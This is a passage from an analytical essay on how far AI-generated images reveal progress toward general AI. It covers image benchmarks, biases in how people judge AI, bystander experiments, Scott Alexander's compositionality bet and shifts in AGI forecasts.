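Some models were far from the trend. GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6-Luna both scored 37 on the index, but they produced good pictures for 44% and 88% of the prompts, respectively. Kimi K3 scored 44 on the index but produced good pictures for only 18% of the prompts, because it completed just nine drawings, all of them good. The judge, GPT-6-Sol, belongs to the same family as the best performers. A viewer could use these drawings to make a rough guess at a model's general ability, but the guess could easily be wrong for any particular model.

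Zhang, Liu and colleagues had seven language models draw objects by choosing up to eight colors and writing out the color of every pixel as a number. The models that drew better in this format were also better at identifying pictures in it (r = 0.87). The study did not compare drawing with abilities outside vision, and two of the models were much better at drawing pictures than at identifying them. An automatic system picked the right label out of 500 for 53% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's drawings, but the model itself identified only 12.5% of the pictures it was given in this format, barely better than guessing among the ten options. Those pictures were derived from photographs, which are probably harder to recognize than simple icons. Even so, a model's ability to draw a recognizable picture is weak evidence that it could identify that picture.

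*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compared image models with language models that draw in code. It used 801 difficult prompts, including one for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passed only if it met every hard requirement. A language model also rated how attractive the pictures were, from 0 to 10.

| System | How it draws | Prompts passed | Attractiveness |
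|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Code | 40.5% | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Code | 37.5% | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Image model | 23.9% | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | Image model | 15.1% | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | Image model | 14.9% | 5.51 |

The system that made the most attractive pictures passed the fewest prompts. Across the wider range of image models in the study, though, the ones people preferred in public comparisons tended to pass more prompts. The language models did best because working things out helps a system pass these prompts, and they could do that without making prettier pictures.

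Rewriting the prompts confirmed this. When GPT-5.6 Sol reworded each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it, the image model's pass rate rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice one, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. A program built to improve prompts made almost no difference. Evidently GPT-Image-2.5 could draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what they should contain. A picture in which the dice add up to 131 is therefore decent evidence that some part of the system can reason, but the realism of the dice is not.

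### When pictures stop showing progress

Any measure stops being useful once everything it measures scores close to full marks. Krakauer tracks this by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. When the spread is nearly zero, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between those models.

Generated images now contain fewer obvious errors. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects, colors and numbers in a simple prompt, the best score in 2023 was 0.61, and recent models score about 0.90. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) compares 18 image models and finds that they differ least in picture quality and most in creative work such as design. All 18 still have weaknesses in anatomy and physical logic, though a viewer has to look for them. These weaknesses fit the poor results of video models on physics benchmarks.

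Informal tests also become too easy to be useful. A horse riding an astronaut, which was very hard for Imagen to generate in 2022, is no longer much of a challenge. In April 2026 Willison shared an image made by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. The astronaut has toes that can grip, but each rider is in the right place.

Generated images still have some room to become more realistic to careful viewers, since the people in Kim and Kim's study classified most portraits correctly. There is much less room for someone who scrolls past a picture without checking it. If pictures look perfect to that person whether or not AI is still advancing, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the lack of visible improvement is no evidence of a slowdown.

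The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick's otter images were already photorealistic before the first result, so anyone who judged AI by how real they looked would have seen little change over those thirteen months.

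Harder prompts can still reveal progress in image generation. OpenAI's first GPT-Image model, from 2025, passed 5.2% of the prompts in GenOlympiad, about a third as many as GPT-Image-2.5 did in 2026. But a viewer would have to check details, such as the total shown on a set of dice, to notice the improvement.

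## When do impressions of AI mislead, and when can they be trusted?

People form opinions of the program that made a picture even if they never check the picture's details. These opinions go wrong in several known ways, some of which make AI look more capable than it is and others less.

### From one performance to general competence

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people overrate machines because they credit a program with everything a person who performed the same way would know. This kind of inference is reasonable with people. In Brooks's example, a tourist who gets sensible directions from a stranger trusts her about bus tickets too. Similarly, a person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one. An image-labeling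 program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any questions about Frisbees. People can make the same mistake with generated images, because anyone who can paint a convincing astronaut on a horse knows a good deal about horses.

Brooks later wrote that such estimates of competence are usually "wildly overinflated". But chatbots that accept images can now answer his Frisbee questions, so the inference that failed in 2017 is often correct today. People still make it in the same way whether or not a system has the competence they infer.

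*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people use a model's right and wrong answers to judge where else it might succeed. Their judgments were consistent enough for a program to predict. But when mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it. After seeing good answers, people rely on a model more widely, including on questions that it gets wrong but a person with the same record would get right.

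In the experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation has some basis for language models, whose benchmark scores tend to rise together, but it is a poor guide to the abilities of a dedicated image generator.

### Seeing a mind behind the output

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by detecting keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it in private.

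*Position* (2024), a critique of claims about AGI, gives a psychological explanation. When people can't see how something works, they interpret its behavior through what they know best, their own experience. AI experts have the same tendency.

A 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen shows that the impression an AI makes may depend little on its ability. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then said which was the person. They chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable program, 21% of the time. ELIZA may have benefited from seeming too unhelpful to be a modern chatbot. The judges chose GPT-4.5 36% of the time when it had only basic instructions, and 73% when the researchers also told it to play a particular kind of person. The model was the same in both cases, so its score doubled because of its manner.

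People also expect a program to share their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted how GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

The usual error with pictures is to credit the program with an artist's intentions. The networks that added the fine detail to DALL-E 2's astronaut never received the caption, but viewers could easily have taken that detail as a sign of an artist's care.

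### Hard for people, easy for programs

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to get computers to play checkers well than to see and move like a one-year-old. People tend to assume the reverse because they judge difficulty by their own effort. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related point that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess compared with other people, who are bad at it.

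*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) lists four explanations for Moravec's paradox. Evolution has had far longer to improve skills such as movement than skills such as chess. Some tasks have far more training data than others. Some depend on knowledge that people can't put into words, and for some the brain may have better methods. The amount of data seems especially relevant to pictures. A painter needs years to learn how light falls on fabric, while an image model can train on an enormous number of photographs that show it.

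Recent AI systems still struggle with some tasks that people find easy. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on understanding what other people perceive, think and feel. On most tasks, the models' accuracy was roughly in line with how often human experts agreed on the answers. But on the perception tasks, the experts agreed every time, and the models' average accuracy was below 30%. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) reports that AI agents easily do some work that would take a person days, but can get completely stuck on an interactive text menu.

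Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested how people judge an AI's overall performance from its answers to individual questions. *Human learning about AI performance*, the registered plan for one of their experiments, defines a question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. The easy and hard questions came from the bottom and top tenths of that scale, based on the answers of 314 people. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered a question correctly. They assumed that questions hard for people would also be hard for ChatGPT, and treated its successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones as more informative about its overall performance than they were.

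An uncanny image combines an impressive success with an elementary mistake. A painter would need years of training to paint a photorealistic hand, but few schoolchildren would give it six fingers. Viewers who focus on the realistic skin will overrate the model, while those who focus on the extra finger will underrate it. This may partly explain why well-informed people can draw opposite conclusions from the same picture.

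### The best of three hundred

In March 2024 OpenAI published *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, which the Toronto group shy kids had made with Sora. Patrick Cederberg, one of the filmmakers, told the trade site fxguide that they had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as they used. They also had to correct the footage by hand, for instance because the balloon kept changing color. Someone who saw only the film would have greatly overestimated the quality of what Sora usually produced.

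A simple calculation shows how much information this kind of selection can destroy. Suppose a good model makes a flawless clip half the time and a poor one makes a flawless clip 1% of the time. A single flawless clip, chosen at random, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.01 = 50 in favor of the good model. Now suppose the company makes 300 clips and shows the best. The good model is practically certain to produce at least one flawless clip. The poor model will do so with probability

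1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95,

if the attempts are independent. The ratio falls from 50 to about 1.05, although the viewer sees exactly the same clip.

Selection can also make a model look worse. A skeptic who collects failures, or a blogger who collects the creepiest images, gives readers an equally unrepresentative sample. A reader who sees only both extremes can't average them to learn what the model's typical output looks like.

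### Achievements that stop counting

The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a program from a person after five minutes of questioning. When GPT-4.5 was assigned a role to play, Jones and Bergen's judges were right about it only 27% of the time. This came about 25 years later than Turing predicted but went well past his threshold, and few researchers treated it as a milestone toward general intelligence.

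Part of this shift comes from how people think of themselves. Once machines can calculate, people may see calculation as less central to being human. In experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023), people who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits, such as personality and morality, as more essential to being human than other participants did.

Awe at generated pictures also seems to wear off with familiarity, as eeriness did for the forum member who remembered DeepDream. If so, someone who judges progress by awe will underestimate it, because a model has to improve just to produce the same reaction.

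People are sometimes right to become less impressed by an early AI feat, since some, such as Deep Blue's win at chess, were easier than expected. Their lower opinion is suspect when the only change is that the feat is no longer new.

### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out questionnaires in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. The often-quoted 10% comes from that one student, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, but the gap between the two conditions is still too large to attribute to chance.

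Latané and Darley also put three ordinary students in the room. Someone reported the smoke in three of eight groups, or 38%. If each student had been as likely to report it as the students who were alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) reports a similar experiment with a fire alarm instead of smoke. It tested 150 people, half in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. The table gives the number who left, with the split between the two rooms calculated from the odds ratios and totals in the paper.

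| Situation | Real room | Virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Beside someone who ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Beside someone who left | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In the real room, 68% of people left when alone and 12% left when beside a passive companion, which is close to the 1968 results. People were more likely to leave if their companion left, even though there was no fire, so other people's behavior can create concern as well as suppress it.

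Research on helping strangers in emergencies supports the same conclusion, but less dramatically. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effects from more than 7,700 people and found that people helped somewhat less when others were present (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker in situations that people saw as dangerous. A 1981 review, described in *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O’Mahony), found that people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. These results are about individuals, and as Philpot (2020) points out, they don't establish how likely it is that at least one person will help. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites security-camera footage of public violence in three countries, in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents.

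In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky interpreted the smoke experiment as showing that people try to look calm because they are afraid of seeming panicky, and that each then takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. He argued that a fire alarm gets people out mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought signs of AGI would be more like smoke under a door, which people could always dispute, so anyone waiting for an alarm would wait too long.

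Grace (2021) accepts much of this but doubts the account of fire alarms. She describes groups that sat through real alarms, and argues that concern about a danger usually builds gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, lists climate change and the ozone hole among risks that people took seriously without any single moment of alarm. Kinateder and Warren's results support her on alarms, because 22 of the 25 people beside a passive companion in the real room stayed while the siren sounded. They also support Yudkowsky's broader point that people are slower to act in calm company.

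The experiments measured what people did, and someone can stay seated while privately worried. Latané and Darley thought their students had come to see the smoke as harmless. Yudkowsky thinks people mistake a fear of looking foolish for doubt about the danger. Either process would affect what people report about a generated image. Someone who first sees it above a hundred amazed comments is likely to report more awe than someone who sees it among colleagues who shrug.

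### How hard the work feels

Experts may be less open to this kind of influence. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* cites a study in which experts relied less on information from others than untrained people did. But AI researchers get a different misleading impression from their daily experience of how hard it is to get anything to work.

Yudkowsky suspects that researchers who say AGI is decades away are often estimating how long it would take them to build it with their current tools and knowledge. Frontier research always feels difficult, since nobody pays a leading researcher to do what has become easy. If the work feels equally hard fifty years before AGI and two years before it, that feeling isn't evidence for either timeline over the other.

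Yudkowsky gives two historical examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. These examples are a selected sample too, because Yudkowsky chose predictions that failed. He admits that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

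A survey of 352 researchers who had presented at machine learning conferences in 2015 is better evidence that such estimates are unreliable. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 44 years. A subset was asked about every occupation instead, and their figure was 121 years. That group had first given dates for several specific jobs, which may have made their final answer later. Still, a forecast that changes by 77 years when the question is reworded can't be based on a detailed model of how AI will develop.

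Yudkowsky also describes questioning a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. The other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60%. They reached about 90% in 2019, so the prediction seems to have held for the two years, but not for much longer.

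### When intuition deserves trust

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies can sometimes sense an infection before a blood test confirms it. People who pick stocks get plenty of practice, but the cues available to them predict very little. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

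An illustrator who uses an image model every day gets excellent feedback on some questions. Each picture appears within about a minute, and anyone can see whether it shows the horse on top of the astronaut, as requested. After thousands of attempts, the illustrator should know fairly well which requests will fail and which parts of a picture need checking.

Regularity is more doubtful. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI systems that are highly competent on some prompts and error-prone on similar ones, so a small change in wording can turn a good answer into a bad one. Companies also change their models, and a user's skill with one version may not carry over to the next. Sora 2 received very different physics scores on the same prompts six months apart.

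Practice does not always correct a false impression. In an experiment by Kandul et al. (2023), people guessed whether a spaceship in a video game would land safely. They were worse at predicting landings by an AI than landings by people, and they underestimated the difference. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that misjudgments of AI can persist through repeated use because AI's capability is hard to learn. It cites research in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. Similarly, the illustrator gets no feedback on errors that nobody notices, such as a strap that merges into a jacket.

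The illustrator's intuition is therefore trustworthy for judging the visible results of a familiar model, but much less so for judging whether the model understands the scene, because a picture that looks right provides little feedback about understanding.

Someone forecasting AGI meets neither condition. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has learned which signs come before it. Yudkowsky imagines watching a thousand Earths and finding that a computer's victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. We have only one Earth, so we have no such statistics. Feedback on a forecast about the next decade also takes a decade, and the forecaster can't then practice on the same question again.

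Forecasting benchmark scores a few months ahead is much closer to the illustrator's situation, because the results arrive soon and there are many of them. Skill at that could help with longer forecasts, but nobody has yet been able to check how well it transfers to forecasting AGI. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for cases where professionals have real skill at some parts of their job and none at others, and often can't tell which is which. The illustrator may feel as sure that AGI is five years away as that the next prompt will work, despite never having seen an AGI forecast turn out right or wrong.

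## How have forecasts made from generated images turned out?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, but some people who looked at generated images in 2022 made predictions whose deadlines have passed. The clearest case is a bet about DALL-E 2's mistakes.

### A bet on five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2. It drew most of the things he asked for but combined them incorrectly. One result of a request for a woman with a raven on her shoulder was a creature that was half human and half raven. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, and he expected them to "go away with a few months of future research". Vitor, one of his readers, thought the mistakes showed that the program lacked an internal model of the world. He called the problem "AI-complete", which means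 that solving it would require general intelligence.

In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the test consisted of five prompts:

1. A woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. A man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting.
3. A child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art.
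4. An astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms, as a 3D render.
5. A farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art.

On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any dispute.

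| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI's raters | 0 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, unofficially | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

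Alexander claimed to have won his bet in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes for Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. After readers protested, Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI outputs, had ten raters judge the pictures. By their ratings, only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly over the llama, partly because the bell looked like a globe, and none of them saw a farmer.

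Surge AI also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses it published mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander knew what each picture was supposed to contain and had bet money on the result, so he could easily have seen a bell where a new viewer saw a ball. When other raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 without knowing which model had made them, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, whereas Alexander had scored Imagen at 3 and DALL-E 2 at 0.

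The rule also favored unreliable models, just as allowing ten attempts at a maze favored Veo 3. If attempts are independent, a model that fails 14 times out of 15 has about an even chance of passing a prompt in ten tries. Parti, another Google model, got a third prompt right on its eleventh picture, which didn't count.

In January 2024 Surge AI counted how many pictures matched each prompt. DALL-E 3 matched the cat prompt in nine of ten pictures and the farmer prompt in only two of ten, and both prompts passed. None of its pictures matched the other three prompts, nor did any of Midjourney's fifty pictures match its prompt.

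On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 85 people answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), and their combined forecast was 90%. Alexander reports 62% from prediction markets. Both favored a win, but DALL-E 3 fell one prompt short, although two of its astronaut pictures came close.

Late in 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reported that Imagen 3 had succeeded on four of the five prompts, with only four pictures per prompt. Alexander accepted three successes from a set that Imagen 3 made that December. He had no official judge by then, so he let the bet run. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he had to attribute the basketball's color to the yellow tint of the whole picture.

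Alexander was right that ordinary progress would fix these mistakes within three years. His original guess of a few months was much too optimistic. His first count for Imagen would have confirmed that guess, but he withdrew the claim. Nineteen months after the bet, the better of the two models that Surge AI tested still fell short.

Vitor conceded, but he complained about Alexander's conduct. In a 2022 comment on Marcus's newsletter, he had disputed the early claim of victory and said he was not conceding. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* lists his objections. He said Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, presumably a reference to the robots, and had then announced a win, retracted it, apologized and announced another, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized. His conduct doesn't change the outcome, since image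 models could draw people by 2025.

### What did the win prove?

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to give each object the right attributes and the right relations to other objects. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them, or on similar scenes, and fixed those failures without giving the model a general ability.

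In less than an hour, Marcus found half a dozen new prompts that GPT-4o illustrated incorrectly. One described five characters lined up on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when it tried to diagnose the errors.

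Alexander replied that GPT-4o could draw other scenes of about the same difficulty, and he pointed to tests by a reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The reader had altered two of Marcus's older examples. ChatGPT correctly drew a purple sphere on a red block on a blue block, and it drew a horse riding a cowboy. It made many errors when drawing a woman writing with her left hand beside a watch set to 3:20. The reader wasn't certain which model had made the pictures.

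Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly generated a nightclub scene of a scientist holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. It is hard to believe that anyone had prepared a model for that scene, so training on the five prompts can't explain all of the improvement. But Marcus is right that five prompts, or fifty like them, don't establish mastery. The tests on both sides are consistent with a model that can handle a few unusual relations but fails as their number grows.

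Alexander's own post includes a failure of this kind. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, while a raven on the fox's shoulder held a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compares this to a person having to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and he expects the problem to go away when AI can draw in stages and check each stage against the prompt. He admits he can't prove this.

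By 2026 image models had improved a lot on prompts like these but were still unreliable. ChatGPT Images 2.0 got the order of the riders right in the picture Willison shared, but the best image model in GenOlympiad still failed about three-quarters of the prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 did much better on GenOlympiad when a language model worked out the scene first, which gives some support to Alexander's idea about planning.

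Marcus predicted in 2025 that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With a year to go, he will probably be right, at least about prompts written to be hard. He added that such failures will be much harder to find once AGI arrives. Using a bad picture in this way to conclude that AI as a whole is weak is about as risky as using a good one to conclude that it is strong, because the image model that miscounts a bear's heads may be a separate program from the agent that can do a freelancer's job.

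The result that proved Alexander right about images also showed that correct images are a weaker sign of general intelligence than Vitor thought. If the problem had been AI-complete, as Vitor believed, five correct pictures would have meant that general intelligence had arrived. He lost because the task, or at least the bet's version of it, needed less than general intelligence.

Alexander thinks that pattern-matching and real understanding differ only in how deep the patterns go, and he counts the bet as one more case in which AI did something that critics thought would need real understanding. The win supports this view a little, because GPT-4o could have failed, but a program improving only at pictures would also have succeeded.

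### Two alarms from 2022

In August 2022 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote in The New York Times that he had spent a few days using DALL-E 2 and become obsessed with it. He urged readers to start taking AI's potential and risks seriously. His column draws only partly on generated images. It opens with DALL-E 2, then turns to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to GPT-3, which writes text, and to Copilot, which writes code. Roose also quotes Jack Clark, then a co-chair of Stanford's AI Index, as saying that even laypeople could now sense AI's progress, though Clark's examples were pieces of writing.

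The column's only numerical forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had raised her probability of "transformational" AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% in two years. She cited systems like GPT-3, so this forecast wasn't about pictures either.

Roose's predictions were cautious, and some have held up. He thought people might soon struggle to tell whether they were talking to a person or a program, as Jones and Bergen's judges later did with GPT-4.5. His suggestion that most photos, videos and text online could be AI-generated "in a few years" is too vague to score. His main claim, that AI deserved more attention than it was getting, is hard to dispute now. Cotra's forecast has almost a decade left to run.

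The other alarm appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, within days of DALL-E 2's announcement. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gave a probability of over 30% that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years. The anonymous author urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds work on AI safety, to raise the alarm. On April 10 the author withdrew that call as rash and ill-conceived, but stood by the probability.

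It is unclear how much images contributed to the author's fear. The post attributes it to the past week's papers. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) quoted the post that April with four links, three to sources on language models and robotics and one to OpenAI's page on DALL-E 2. A later copy of the post omits the DALL-E 2 link. The author evidently counted the image model as evidence at first, but both versions give the same probability and range of years, so removing DALL-E 2 did not change the forecast.

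The author's explanation in the comments on the retracted post doesn't rely on pictures either. The author argued that the new papers supplied much of what was needed to build something like AlphaGo that acts in the real world, and that five years of research might well combine the pieces.

The post's forecast of three to seven years from April 2022 covers April 2025 to April 2029, so the window is still open in December 2026. The post never defined "extremely dangerous", and one commenter complained at the time that this would let the author claim to have been right whatever happened. The forecast has still held up better than much of the criticism. One critic strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Less than five years later, the best agent succeeds on about two-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the heads of large companies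 say AGI is here.

Two other critics, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), offered a bet at even odds in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. The events included a score above 90% on a mathematics benchmark, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. None of the events involved generating an image. The withdrawn post's author offered to take the bet, and the two critics ended up betting against two people. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, about two years before the deadline.

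Barnett later wrote that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen these were poor predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, random guessing gets 25%, and scores were already trending toward 90%. Someone could have won this bet by reading charts of test scores, without seeing a generated image. Losing the bet also didn't commit Barnett to the view that AGI was near. In the comments under the offer, Barnett describes a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

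### Did forecasts move when the pictures improved?

If impressive images change people's expectations about AGI, forecasts should shift when new image models come out. One Metaculus question asks when a single system will pass several tests, including a Turing test, an SAT exam and a video game. None of the tests involves drawing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reports that the predicted date had stayed around the 2040s for about a year, then dropped to 2033 within a week in April 2022. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) had recorded 2036 a few days earlier.

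DALL-E 2 had just come out, along with PaLM, a large language model from Google, and Chinchilla, which showed how to train language models more efficiently. The graph doesn't show which of them moved the forecast, if any did. Alexander didn't think they were bigger advances than the original DALL-E or GPT-3. The predicted date had also moved a lot before then, from as early as 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021.

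Alexander suspected an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. Many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just published a despairing post about AI that contained no new argument about dates.

New participants may also have shifted the median date without anybody changing their mind. A commenter on Leong's post noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. The median of 354 forecasts is roughly the 177th earliest. If all 70 newcomers gave early dates and the original forecasters changed nothing, that would be the 107th earliest of the original 284 forecasts, which used to be at the 38th percentile. Its date could easily be several years earlier than the old median. This is the extreme case, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which would increase the newcomers' effect.

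The forecast dates kept moving earlier. By December 9, 2022, the forecast was October 2027, according to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). New image generators came out during that period, but so did ChatGPT. In the discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter placed the turning point in December 2021, about four months before DALL-E 2, and couldn't think of anything to explain it. Another extended the 2022 trend in a straight line, which gave an AGI date of Halloween 2023.

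*What will happen in 2026 related to* (2025), a page from a prediction market, gave Metaculus' AGI estimate on December 24, 2025 as May 2033. This estimate probably comes from a stricter Metaculus question, so it doesn't show that forecasters had become more skeptical.

Surveys of researchers are less affected by a sudden influx of newcomers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) collected 738 responses from machine learning researchers between June 12 and August 3, 2022, just after DALL-E 2 and Imagen were announced. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. That was only two years earlier than the 2061 date from the 2016 survey, despite six years of progress that included the images that had so impressed Roose.

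The forecast changed much more in the next survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a forecast of 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than the slightly corrected 2022 figure of 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, which fits the idea that generated text influenced experts more than generated images did, but two surveys can't establish this. Image models also improved over that year, and machine learning researchers may have been less surprised by DALL-E 2 than the public was because they had read the papers behind it. The wording of the question still affected the forecast far more than a year of news did. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of all occupations, the forecast was 2116.

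### Being right about images and being right about AGI

Some forecasters have done well on narrow questions. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checks the near-term predictions of the 352 researchers from the 2016 survey and finds only one miss, about the video game Angry Birds. But the same panel's long-range forecast depended heavily on how the question was worded. Alexander writes that he would have been in awe of them if he had not seen the second survey.

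AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took its 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores, and that their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is a reason to take the 2030 forecast seriously, but it doesn't test that forecast.

Alexander's record with images is shorter. He made one correct three-year forecast, one guess of a few months that was badly off, and one premature announcement. Together with the 90% on Metaculus, this suggests that people who were impressed by image models in 2022 were right about the direction of progress but expected results too soon. On general AI, some less alarmed people expected progress to be slower than it was, as Barnett and Besiroglu did with benchmarks. So someone who noticed a bias in forecasts about images couldn't simply have applied the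 same correction to forecasts about AGI.

All of these people chose to publish their predictions. Most viewers who saw a picture in 2022 and felt that AGI was near wrote nothing down, so any mistakes they made went unrecorded. The surviving forecasts are also far from independent. Leong attributed the move on Metaculus to papers he found through the LessWrong post, Alexander wrote about the same move on a blog that many forecasters read, and all of them were reacting to the same few weeks of news. Several correct forecasts from April 2022 are therefore little stronger as evidence than one.

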